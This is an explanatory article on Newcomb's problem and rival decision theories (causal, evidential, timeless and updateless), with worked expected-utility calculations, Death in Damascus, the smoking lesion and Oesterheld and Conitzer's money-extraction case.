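# Timeless and updateless decision theory, and how an agent should treat the correlation between its own choice and the rest of the world

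## Newcomb's problem and the ways a choice can be correlated with the world

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow from her choice. In online posts in 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory and Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory. Both theories concern how much weight an agent should give to correlations between her choice and things she does not cause, a question that had by then divided philosophers for forty years. For example, someone may have already predicted her choice and acted on the prediction, or another person who reasons just as she does may be facing the same choice.

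Decision theorists describe an agent by her credences, the probabilities she gives to the ways the world might be, and her utilities, which measure how much she wants each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how to measure utility. An agent likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4, the average utility of the ticket. This kind of average, with each outcome's utility weighted by its probability, is called an expected utility, and the orthodox rule is to choose the option with the highest one. The rival theories all accept this rule but disagree about which probabilities to use. In the problems below, a dollar stands for one unit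 of utility.

### The problem and its arithmetic

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast her choice and left. If it predicted that she would take only box B, it put the million there; otherwise it left box B empty. The agent knows all of this. The 99% figure comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). Robert Nozick, who first published the problem in 1969, gave no figure and made both boxes opaque, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) points out. He also closed a loophole by specifying that box B stays empty if the predictor expects the agent to flip a coin.

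| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent calculates how much money she should expect given each choice. If she takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it, so her expectation is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. If she takes both, her expectation is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, which is $979,000 less.

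Now suppose she reasons that the money is either in the box or not, and that nothing she does will change that. Let p be her credence that box B is full, whatever she is about to do. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p. It is also better in each column of the table, which decision theorists call dominance.

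The first calculation favors one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin flip. With accuracy q, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000. One-boxing is therefore worth more when q is above 0.5005. Many readers of *Scientific American* worked out this cutoff in 1973. It assumes that the second half-million is worth as much to the agent as the first. If the thousand were worth a hundredth of the million to her instead of a thousandth, the cutoff would rise to 0.505.

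Those readers had written in response to a column by Martin Gardner, who passed the letters to Nozick. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) includes Nozick's report on the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the problem. Eighty-nine writers would take one box and 37 would take both; 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four thought that the predictor could not exist, and five proposed to cheat. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of them favoured two boxes and 31.2% one. The two sides disagree even though they expect the same payoffs. As Nozick told his correspondents, the two-boxer believes that she will walk away with only $1,000, and still thinks it best to take both boxes.

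### The same problem with another person in place of the predictor

David Lewis, a Princeton philosopher and a two-boxer, argued that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the much more familiar prisoner's dilemma. The strangeness of the predictor, which makes many people doubt they can learn from the problem, is therefore inessential on his view. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. With payoffs to match Newcomb's problem, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. In the twin version, each player also knows that the other reasons exactly as she does.

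Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, describes each prisoner as having a thousand dollars to take or leave, and as receiving a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand. Nothing a prisoner does affects whether his own million arrives. Newcomb's problem differs only in that the million depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. But the prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it, and nobody need even form a belief about what the agent will do. The million only has to depend on some process whose result would be good evidence about the choice. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and seeing what it does. The replica may be flesh and blood or a pattern of bits in a computer. The most readily available replica is another person in the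 same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

Lewis works out the cutoff for an agent who may trust the predictive process more after one choice than after the other. He averages her credence that it is right given that she takes the thousand and her credence that it is right given that she declines. The two calculations conflict when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With these payoffs the cutoff is again 0.5005, which is low enough that the problem can arise even if the other prisoner is a very poor replica. Lewis concedes in a footnote that both calculations favour defection if the two players are too unlike, if they tend to choose at random, or if r is large. The equivalence therefore holds for players who think they are sufficiently alike. Lewis thought that such cases were "deplorably common in real life", and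 he would defect in all of them, even against a partner certain to choose as he did.

### Why an act and a fact go together

The argument for taking both boxes has the same form as a plainly bad argument. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with this example. The reasoning fails because studying makes passing more likely. Here **the act causes the fact**, and everyone agrees that the student should take the correlation into account.

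In 1969, Nozick considered and rejected the rule that dominance is a safe guide only when the facts are probabilistically independent of the act. This rule would correct the student's reasoning, but it would also rule out the two-boxer's argument. Nozick's counterexample is a man who knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also gives its carriers a tendency toward scholarship. T had neither the gene nor the tendency. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he could argue for choosing baseball because an academic career would be a sign that S was his father and that he will die young. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The career and the disease are correlated because the gene is a common cause of both, and choosing baseball does not remove the gene. Later writers mostly discuss a variant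 in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer.

Nozick concluded that the decision should depend on whether the act influences the fact. By that test the agent should take both boxes, because the choice doesn't influence the contents of box B, just as the son's choice doesn't influence who his father is. But Nozick cautioned that comparing a hard case with an easy one isn't enough to settle it, because whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently.

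Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the relevant difference is that a good predictor works out what the agent will decide, whereas a gene does not work out what its carrier will decide. The predictor computes or models the same decision as the agent, so they compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators doing the same calculation. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, had used calculators to argue that this correlation does not fit into an ordinary causal account. Suppose that one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both set to multiply 123 by 456, and that an observer knows the exact physical state in which each one starts. By the usual rules for causal models, if she knows all the causes of two events and has seen none of their joint effects, learning about one event should not change what she expects of the other. Yet when she sees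 56,088 on the Martian display, she learns what the Venusian display shows, because she knew the starting states but had not worked out the arithmetic. Yudkowsky therefore adds the result of the computation to the causal model as a separate item on which both displays depend. Yudkowsky and Soares later named this relation subjunctive dependence, in which two systems that compute the same function both depend on that function. A coincidental match does not create this dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

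Correlation through shared computation may just be a common cause under another name. Two calculators made on Earth share a long history, and in Newcomb's problem the agent's earlier state of mind influences both the prediction and the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that calculators on opposite sides of the universe would still agree if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. That is a fair reply for calculators, but it leaves a gap for Newcomb's problem, because the usual statement specifies the predictor's accuracy and not the method. A predictor who read off a gene that inclines people to one-box could have the same record and fill the boxes in the same way without modelling anyone's reasoning. The two calculations above would give the same results, but this would be a different problem for a theory based on shared computation.

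### Conditioning and intervention

A causal graph shows what depends directly on what. For Newcomb's problem a small one will do:

- state of mind → prediction → contents of box B → payoff
- state of mind → act → payoff

Suppose that half of all agents are in a state of mind that leads them to one-box, that the other half are in one that leads them to two-box, and that the predictor reads the state correctly 99% of the time. Conditioning on an act means supposing that it happens and updating every probability accordingly, as one would after hearing news. Given that the agent takes one box, she must have been in the one-boxing state, so the probability that box B is full rises from 50% to 99%. The inference goes from the act back to its cause, the state of mind, and then forward from the state of mind to the prediction and the contents of the box.

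Intervening on the act means setting it from outside, by deleting the arrow that leads into it, fixing its value and recomputing only what lies downstream. The act then carries no information about the state of mind, so box B is full with probability 50% whichever act one sets. One-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so two-boxing again has a $1,000 advantage. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the general theory of such graphs, in which an intervention is usually written do(...).

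Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* brings out the contrast with a pair of sentences. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did: that is true, since Kennedy was shot. If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have: that is a claim about how events would have run from a changed starting point, and most people doubt it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) scores acts by supposition of the first sort and causal decision theory (CDT) by supposition of the second. With a for an act, o for an outcome and U for utility, the formulas are:

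- EDT: choose the a that maximises Σ P(o | a) · U(o)
- CDT: choose the a that maximises Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

The sums run over all outcomes, and P already includes whatever the agent has observed. An agent who follows CDT uses intervention to choose, not to forecast. As Stalnaker (1980) points out, an agent who has rationally taken both boxes would also be rational to bet that she will not get the million. Timeless decision theory also uses intervention, but its adherents add a node to the graph for the output of the agent's decision procedure, with arrows to both the act and the prediction, and intervene on that node instead of on the act.

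### From Nozick to the posts of 2009

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, invented the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin Kruskal, at a cocktail party that Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick wrote about the problem in his dissertation and then in his 1969 essay, which prompted many papers.

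CDT grew out of the attempt to defend two-boxing without giving up expected utility. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Stalnaker suggested weighting each outcome by the probability that it would follow if the agent performed the act, instead of its probability given the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978, distinguishing an expected utility that measures how welcome an act would be as news from one that measures how well it would serve the agent's goals. Lewis gave his own version in 1981 and complained that the non-causal theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

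Most philosophers then chose between these two theories, and the writers who looked for something else worked largely outside that debate. Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the idea of superrationality to a 1985 book by Douglas Hofstadter, who held that equally rational players should expect to reach the same answer and should therefore cooperate. Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* included a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

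Discussion then moved to LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky had founded in February 2009. People there referred to his timeless theory for months before he explained it. On 13 August, Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, stopped waiting for the explanation and proposed his own theory. He imagined an AI with access to its own source code, and asked what would logically follow if that code returned a particular output on a given input. Every program that contains the code or an equivalent will run differently depending on that output, and Dai treated the physical universe as one such program. The AI picks the output that makes those programs run as it prefers, and never explicitly updates its probabilities on what it has observed. Others later named this updateless decision theory.

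Yudkowsky's summary appeared within a week. It opens with Dai asking why Yudkowsky had not explained the main idea earlier and saved people the guessing. Yudkowsky reduced the theory to one instruction: an agent should choose as if she were deciding the output of the abstract computation she carries out, everywhere that computation runs. Drescher responded the next day by proposing metacircular decision theory. Yudkowsky's reply began as a comment but grew long enough to become an article, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009). He considered his own theory unfinished. Nobody had a general method for drawing causal graphs that include the results of computations, and he thought that Dai and another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, might already have solved one of the remaining problems with an updateless approach.

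## How causal decision theory cuts the action off from its causes

Lewis stated his 1981 version of causal decision theory without causal graphs. The agent starts by listing her dependency hypotheses. Each one is a complete account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She gives each hypothesis a credence, works out how good each act would be if that hypothesis were true, and averages. With K for a dependency hypothesis and u(a, K) for the utility of act a when K holds, the formula is:

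- U(a) = Σ P(K) · u(a, K)

The credence P(K) is the same for every act. Take the student who argued that studying was wasted effort, and suppose that passing is worth 10 to him and the effort of studying lowers his utility by 1. He thinks there is a 20% chance he will pass whatever he does, a 30% chance he will fail whatever he does, and a 50% chance he will pass only if he studies. Studying is then worth 0.2 × 9 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.5 × 9 = 6, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. His argument went wrong because he divided the possibilities into passing and failing, which are not hypotheses about how his result depends on studying.

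In Newcomb's problem there are two dependency hypotheses, one for a full box B and one for an empty box, and the formula gives two-boxing its usual $1,000 advantage. The formula works only if the agent divides the possibilities this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses another division, into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". These are not dependency hypotheses, because once the contents of the box are fixed, her act determines whether the prediction is right. If she used them anyway, with credences of 0.99 and 0.01, the formula would favour one-boxing, as evidential decision theory does.

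### The same calculation on a graph

In the graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's state of mind s influences both her act a and, through the prediction, the contents b of box B. The act and the contents together fix the outcome o. The probability of any complete history is a product:

- P(s) · P(b | s) · P(a | s) · P(o | a, b)

Deleting the arrow into the act removes the factor P(a | s). Adding up over the states of mind then leaves the upper line below, and ordinary conditioning gives the lower one:

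- P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(b) · P(o | a, b)
- P(o | a) = Σ P(b | a) · P(o | a, b)

The sums run over the possible contents of the box. Multiplying the upper line by the utility of each outcome and adding up gives Lewis's formula, with the contents of the box as the dependency hypotheses. The methods agree whenever the hypotheses cover everything that matters to the agent but that her act does not influence. An agent who is unsure which graph is correct can average over the candidates.

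The independence assumption is therefore P(K | do(a)) = P(K), which means that the weights on the dependency hypotheses stay the same whichever act the agent supposes she performs. She can still believe that her act is correlated with the contents of the box. Even if she is sure that 99% of one-boxers find a full box, she leaves that correlation out when she compares her options.

### Reasons to ignore the correlation

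Dominance is the main reason. If one act is better than another under every dependency hypothesis, its average is higher whatever credence the agent gives each hypothesis, so the agent need not know how good the predictor is. The causal theorist Howard Sobel, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that even a perfect predictor does not change this. The one-boxer is then certain of her million, but she would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes.

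Lewis granted that the non-causal theory is simple and elegant, but he objected that it manages the news by favouring acts because they bring good news about matters the agent can't control. James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, applies the same thought to the boxes. He argues that the contents of box B are part of the agent's situation, and that a causal agent makes the best of it. When critics object that one-boxers end up richer, he replies that the predictor rewards irrationality. A causal theorist can also agree that, before the prediction, it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, but still hold that one-boxing itself is irrational.

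Some two-boxers reject the dominance argument. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle and instead base their case for two-boxing on a link between rational choice and the value an act would actually have. So a counterexample to the principle need not refute two-boxing.

### Whether an agent may predict her own act

Another defence of causal decision theory objects to the evidential calculation's use of P(K | a). This is usually defined as P(K and a) divided by P(a), so the agent must have a credence about what she herself will do. Isaac Levi held that she should have none while deliberating, because deliberation crowds out prediction. Wolfgang Spohn had defended a similar ban in the 1970s, though he later argued that a better causal model favours one-boxing. If the ban is right, Lewis's formula has an advantage because it contains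 no act probabilities. Levi himself did not side with the causal theorists. He thought that Newcomb's problem also rested on the mistake of assigning such credences, and he rejected Joyce's causal theory because it allows them.

Joyce replied that CDT can do without credences about acts but that an agent may have them. A common way to measure a person's credences, by seeing which bets she will accept, fails for her own acts because a bet on what she will do can change what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a bet to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. Joyce also holds that an agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence she had beforehand, because her decision gives her new evidence.

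The ban is also hard to keep in Newcomb's problem. The agent believes that the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever option she takes, and Lewis's formula requires her to have a credence that box B is full. By the rules of probability, P(full) = 0.99 × P(one-box) + 0.01 × P(two-box), so a credence of 0.5 that the box is full commits her to a credence of 0.5 that she will take one box. To avoid this, she would have to give up either her credence about the box or her belief about the predictor's accuracy.

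### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the agent expects herself to do. Gibbard and Harper described a problem in which the better option depends on what the agent expects to do. A man in Damascus knows that Death is due to meet him at midnight. He can stay or go to Aleppo, and he will live if Death is waiting in the other city. Death is a good predictor and has already predicted where he will be.

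Suppose that Death is right 90% of the time wherever the man goes, that survival is worth 1, and that dying is worth 0.

| Man's credence that he will go to Aleppo | Chance that Death is in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.18 | 0.82 |

When the man expects to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks much safer. But as he leans towards Aleppo, he gets evidence that Death is there, and Damascus looks safer. Neither choice is ratifiable, meaning that neither remains the best by causal standards once he supposes he has made it. Tossing a coin would help if Death could not foresee how it would land, since the man would then survive half the time and have no reason to prefer either city.

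Brian Skyrms proposed treating deliberation as the agent's continual revision of his credences about what he will do. At each stage, the agent raises the probability of any act that looks better than his current overall prospects and lowers the probability of the others. One version of the rule multiplies each act's probability by the act's value divided by the average value. Under this rule, a man who starts at 10% for Aleppo moves to 34%, 46% and 49%, and settles at 50%, where both cities look equally good.

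Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, uses this model to argue that CDT never required an agent to act on his first calculation. In his view, expected utilities should guide action only when they reflect all the available evidence about what the acts would cause and are consistent with the agent's being confident that he will do what is best. He tests this view on a case that Andy Egan offered as a refutation of CDT. An assassin can shoot at a tyrant or refrain. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and refraining 0. Thirty percent of people have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Seventy percent of people with the lesion would shoot, compared with only 10% of those without it.

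At first the assassin's chance of having the lesion is 30%, so shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4. If he decides to shoot, the chance rises to 75% and the value of shooting falls to −5. If he decides to refrain, the chance falls to 12.5% and shooting would have been worth 7.5. The initial value of 4 assumes that he is unlikely to shoot, so he cannot both act on it and believe that he will do what is best. Joyce's equilibrium is where the chance of the lesion is 50% and both acts are worth 0. The probability that he shoots at that point depends on what he holds fixed while he revises his beliefs. If he keeps the rates at which people with and without the lesion shoot, it is 40%. If he keeps the chance of a lesion given each act, it is 60%. Joyce prefers to keep the rates of shooting fixed but says that he has no principled argument against the alternative.

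Frank Arntzenius agrees that in such cases deliberation ends in a set of probabilities for the acts instead of a single act. He thinks an act is less rational if the agent knows he will regret it. Joyce denies this for cases in which no act is ratifiable, and allows the assassin to shoot or refrain. Ralph Wedgwood and Arif Ahmed reject both answers because they think deliberation should settle on an option. In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow revises the causal theory so that its advice does not depend on how likely the agent thinks each act is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and David Barnett compare two options by measuring how much better or worse each act is than its alternative, given that the agent performs it. With Joyce's numbers, the result is −5 for shooting and −7.5 for refraining, so the measure favours shooting, which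 Egan thought clearly irrational.

The deliberational repairs give causal theorists a consistent account of these cases, but they do not make the man in Damascus any safer. If Death can predict which city the man will pick once he is indifferent between the two, the man still dies 90% of the time.

### Buying a box at an expected loss

No option in Death in Damascus is safe, and a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem still leaves with $1,000 more than she brought. In both cases a causal theorist can blame the circumstances for the agent's poor result. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a problem in which an agent who follows causal decision theory pays to play, even though she could walk away at no cost.

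A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she cannot predict.

Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. These add up to 1. Each box holds money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so the chance of being full is p₀ + p₂ for box 1 and p₀ + p₁ for box 2. The two chances add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. By the causal formula, buying that box is worth at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and buying nothing is worth $0, so he buys a box.

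But the seller has probably predicted which box he buys, so that box has only a 25% chance of holding money, and the expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. The buyer agrees with this figure once he has paid, because he then updates on his choice. An evidential agent makes the same calculation before paying, so she doesn't buy a box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A causal agent treats his own future choices like any other event, so on Monday he forecasts that he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. A series of choices that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and some of the most influential arguments for maximising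 expected utility appeal to the need to avoid Dutch books.

The seller can profit even if she predicts only slightly better than chance, provided that she adjusts the prize, which answers the objection that nobody could predict a causal agent well enough. If her accuracy were 55%, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer would value at least one of them at $1.05 or more, and the box he bought would be worth $0.945 on average. If the buyer were a deterministic program, a seller who had its source code could predict it perfectly. Tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict would protect the buyer in the original problem, but a causal agent never strictly prefers to toss it, and an extra cent in one box may break the tie that would make him willing to. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty the boxes if she saw one. A causal agent would then avoid randomising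 because it would cause a loss.

The deliberational repairs do not help either. Buying box 1, buying box 2 and buying nothing are all unratifiable, and the derivation holds for any values of p₀, p₁ and p₂, including those the buyer would reach at Joyce's equilibrium. Under another modification, the agent follows on Tuesday the plan he would have committed to on Monday. This saves him the $0.20, but he still loses an expected $0.25 in the one-stage problem because he still buys a box there.

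A more promising repair lets the buyer use several sets of credences instead of one, including a set on which box 1 is probably empty and a set on which box 2 is. He judges each option by the set that is worst for it. He then buys nothing, and he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this repair, although they call their case devastating for orthodox CDT. Their argument is therefore strong against the formula as Lewis wrote it but much weaker as an argument for one-boxing.

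*Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a similar bet without a fallible predictor. Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 pays $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false; Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is better by $9 either way. But P concerns the causes of her choice and is true exactly when she takes Bet 2, so she is certain to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and to win $1 if she takes Bet 2. Adam Elga and Boris Kment, among others, have proposed amendments to CDT for cases that depend on determinism in this way, while Joyce defends the theory as it stands.

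### The successor a causal agent would write

A causal agent who expects such problems may want to change how she will choose. Suppose she is a program that can rewrite itself at noon, and she will face two Newcomb problems in the evening. One predictor copied her code at 11 a.m. and the other will copy it at 1 p.m. Each is right about her evening choice 99% of the time. The earlier one can be this accurate because it can predict how she will rewrite herself.

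What she does at noon affects the copy made at 1 o'clock, which in turn affects what the later predictor puts in its box. Installing a rule to one-box with that predictor is worth $990,000, and a rule to two-box is worth $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to install the one-boxing rule instead. She cannot affect the copy made at 11 o'clock, so however likely she thinks it is that the earlier predictor's box is full, a rule to two-box with that predictor adds $1,000. She therefore writes a successor that takes one box from the later predictor and both boxes from the earlier one, although the two predictors are equally accurate and offer the same payoffs. For the same reason, her successor would cooperate with a twin copied from it after noon and defect against a twin copied from her before noon.

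Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that the theory is flawed, because they expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use. Joyce and another causal theorist, Simon Burgess, accept the inconsistency as rational. They have a reasonable case in Newcomb's problem, where the causal agent whose code was copied at 11 o'clock can fairly be called unlucky. She applies one rule throughout, and her advice to herself changes because an event has changed what she can affect. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an evidential agent changes her mind in a similar way when both boxes are transparent and she sees what is in them.

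Bad luck explains the $0.20 payment less well. The prediction is already fixed when the buyer pays on Monday, and he neither loses control of anything nor learns anything about the boxes before Tuesday. He pays only because he evaluates Tuesday's choice as a forecast on Monday and as an intervention on Tuesday. A causal theorist can reply that rationality applies to each choice separately and not to the sequence, which makes the theory consistent but leaves the buyer $0.20 poorer. If he could rewrite himself on Monday, he would save the $0.20, but he would install a rule to buy whichever box he then thought more likely to be full. He would still expect to lose $0.25 after installing it. He would have to rewrite himself before Sunday's prediction to install a rule that refuses both boxes.

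## How evidential decision theory takes the action as news

An evidential agent treats each option as news and picks the one that would make the world look best if she learned she would take it. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, trace her disagreement with a causal agent to one term: she weights the factors K that her act a does not influence by P(K | a) instead of P(K).

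The evidential agent therefore needs only a set of probabilities that covers her acts along with everything else, not a causal model. Arif Ahmed, the theory's leading defender, illustrates this with a medieval soldier who can spend his last thirty florins on armour or on getting drunk. A predictor tells him that he will die in tomorrow's battle, and such predictions come true 99% of the time whether or not people wear armour. Armour still stops arrows, but buying it would not be evidence that he will survive, so an evidential soldier gets drunk.

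### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The standard objection is the smoking lesion, the later variant of Nozick's case of the inherited disease. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking. It also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking itself does not cause cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000, and she can't tell whether she has the lesion. Suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Conditioning on each act gives:

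- smoke: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000
- refrain: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

These are the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, so an evidential agent doesn't smoke. She would refrain even if the lesion were more common among smokers than among non-smokers by just over a tenth of a percentage point. A causal agent smokes, because refraining would not remove the lesion, and most philosophers agree with the causal agent.

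In the early 1980s Ellery Eells replied that a careful evidential agent would smoke too. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and the agent can notice what she wants. Suppose she feels a craving, and 90% of people with a craving like hers have the lesion. Her chance of escaping cancer is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 10.8%. Among people with this craving, those who smoke have the lesion no more often than those who refrain, so her choice gives her no further evidence. Smoking is worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000. This is the tickle defence, in which the "tickle" is any inner sign that already carries the evidence the act would have given. Eells thought a rational agent always has such a sign, because a common cause can influence a rational choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, which she can know.

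Ahmed builds on this defence in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He argues that if the two theories agree in realistic medical cases, evidential decision theory is simpler because it does not use causal information, and causal theorists need to give an example in which that information improves a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject evidential decision theory, also think the smoking lesion is unfair to it. In a population of evidential agents who refrain, nobody smokes, so smoking is not correlated with the lesion. The problem's statistics are accurate only if the agent lives among people who choose differently from her and does not know that they do. Abram Demski has argued that some agents cannot be placed in the problem.

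### Whether the same defence removes the case for one box

If an agent's desires reveal what the lesion has done to her, they may also reveal what the predictor saw in her. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, accepted this consequence and looked for a version of the theory on which the agent takes both boxes. He proposed accepting only ratifiable decisions, which the agent still prefers to carry out once she supposes she has made them. Suppose the predictor forecasts the agent's decision, and her hand might slip after she decides. If she has decided to take one box, box B is full with probability 99% whatever her hand does. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so the decision is not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both, doing so is worth $11,000 and taking only box B is worth $10,000, so that decision is ratifiable.

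Jeffrey also held that an agent acts on the beliefs she has at the end of deliberation, when she knows her own mind and her act gives her no further evidence. Skyrms objected that deliberation may never reach that point. Let g be the gap between her probability that box B is full given that she takes one box and her probability that it is full given that she takes both. One-boxing is worth g × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than two-boxing, so the options tie when g is 0.001. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, she keeps leaning towards whichever act currently looks better. He assumed that the gap closes as she becomes certain of either act. An undecided agent starts with a large gap and leans towards one box. As she grows surer, the gap shrinks to 0.001 and she stops, because leaning any further would make two-boxing look better. For example, if the gap is 0.98 when she is evenly divided and shrinks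 in proportion to the product of the two acts' probabilities, she stops with a 0.03% chance of taking both boxes. In Skyrms's words, she is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up certain of two-boxing only if she was almost certain of it at the start.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, answers that the gap should depend on how much the agent has learned about her own attitudes, not on how sure she is of what she will do. In his model, the gap keeps closing as long as any correlation remains, even when the options tie. The agent may lean towards one-boxing at first, but once the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing looks better, and she leans towards it until she is certain she will do it. Skyrms's agent stops at the tie because she takes equal values as a sign that she has nothing more to learn, although her acts and the contents of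 the box are still correlated.

The model works only if reflection can uncover what the predictor used. Huttegger limits his result to agents who act with integrity, meaning that their choices come only from their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they endorse. If an agent thinks the predictor knows something about how she decides that she cannot discover herself, the gap may not close and she may take one box. With these payoffs the reflection has to be almost complete, since a remaining gap of 0.002 is worth $2,000, more than the $1,000 in box A. Lewis complained that a decision theory should also guide people who do not know their own minds. Huttegger replies that causal decision theory is demanding too, since an agent may be unable to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He adds that one should compare the best version of each theory.

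An evidentialist who wants to smoke and also take one box can argue that a craving exists before the agent starts to deliberate, whereas a good predictor forecasts the result of her deliberation, which she does not know until she has finished. The tickle defence therefore removes the reason to take one box when the predictor relies on things the agent can already observe in herself, but it is much weaker against a predictor who works through her reasoning.

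### Predictors who know only ordinary facts

Ahmed has described Newcomb's problem as science fiction that no real person will ever face. Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, disagrees. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), he describes predictors who know only ordinary facts about a person, such as where she was born, whether she has studied philosophy and how large her brain is. He concludes that such predictors could be accurate enough for the two theories to conflict, and that the rational choice in these cases is to take both boxes.

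In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. These forecasts are correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. For an evidential agent who doesn't know her group, taking one box has an expected value of $770,000, and taking both has an expected value of $231,000.

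If she learns her group and the predictor's rule, the correlation disappears. Whatever she does, box B is certain to be full in the smaller group and has a 13.9% probability of being full in the larger one, so she would take both boxes in either case. She therefore takes one box now, knowing that she would take two if she learned these facts, whichever group she was in.

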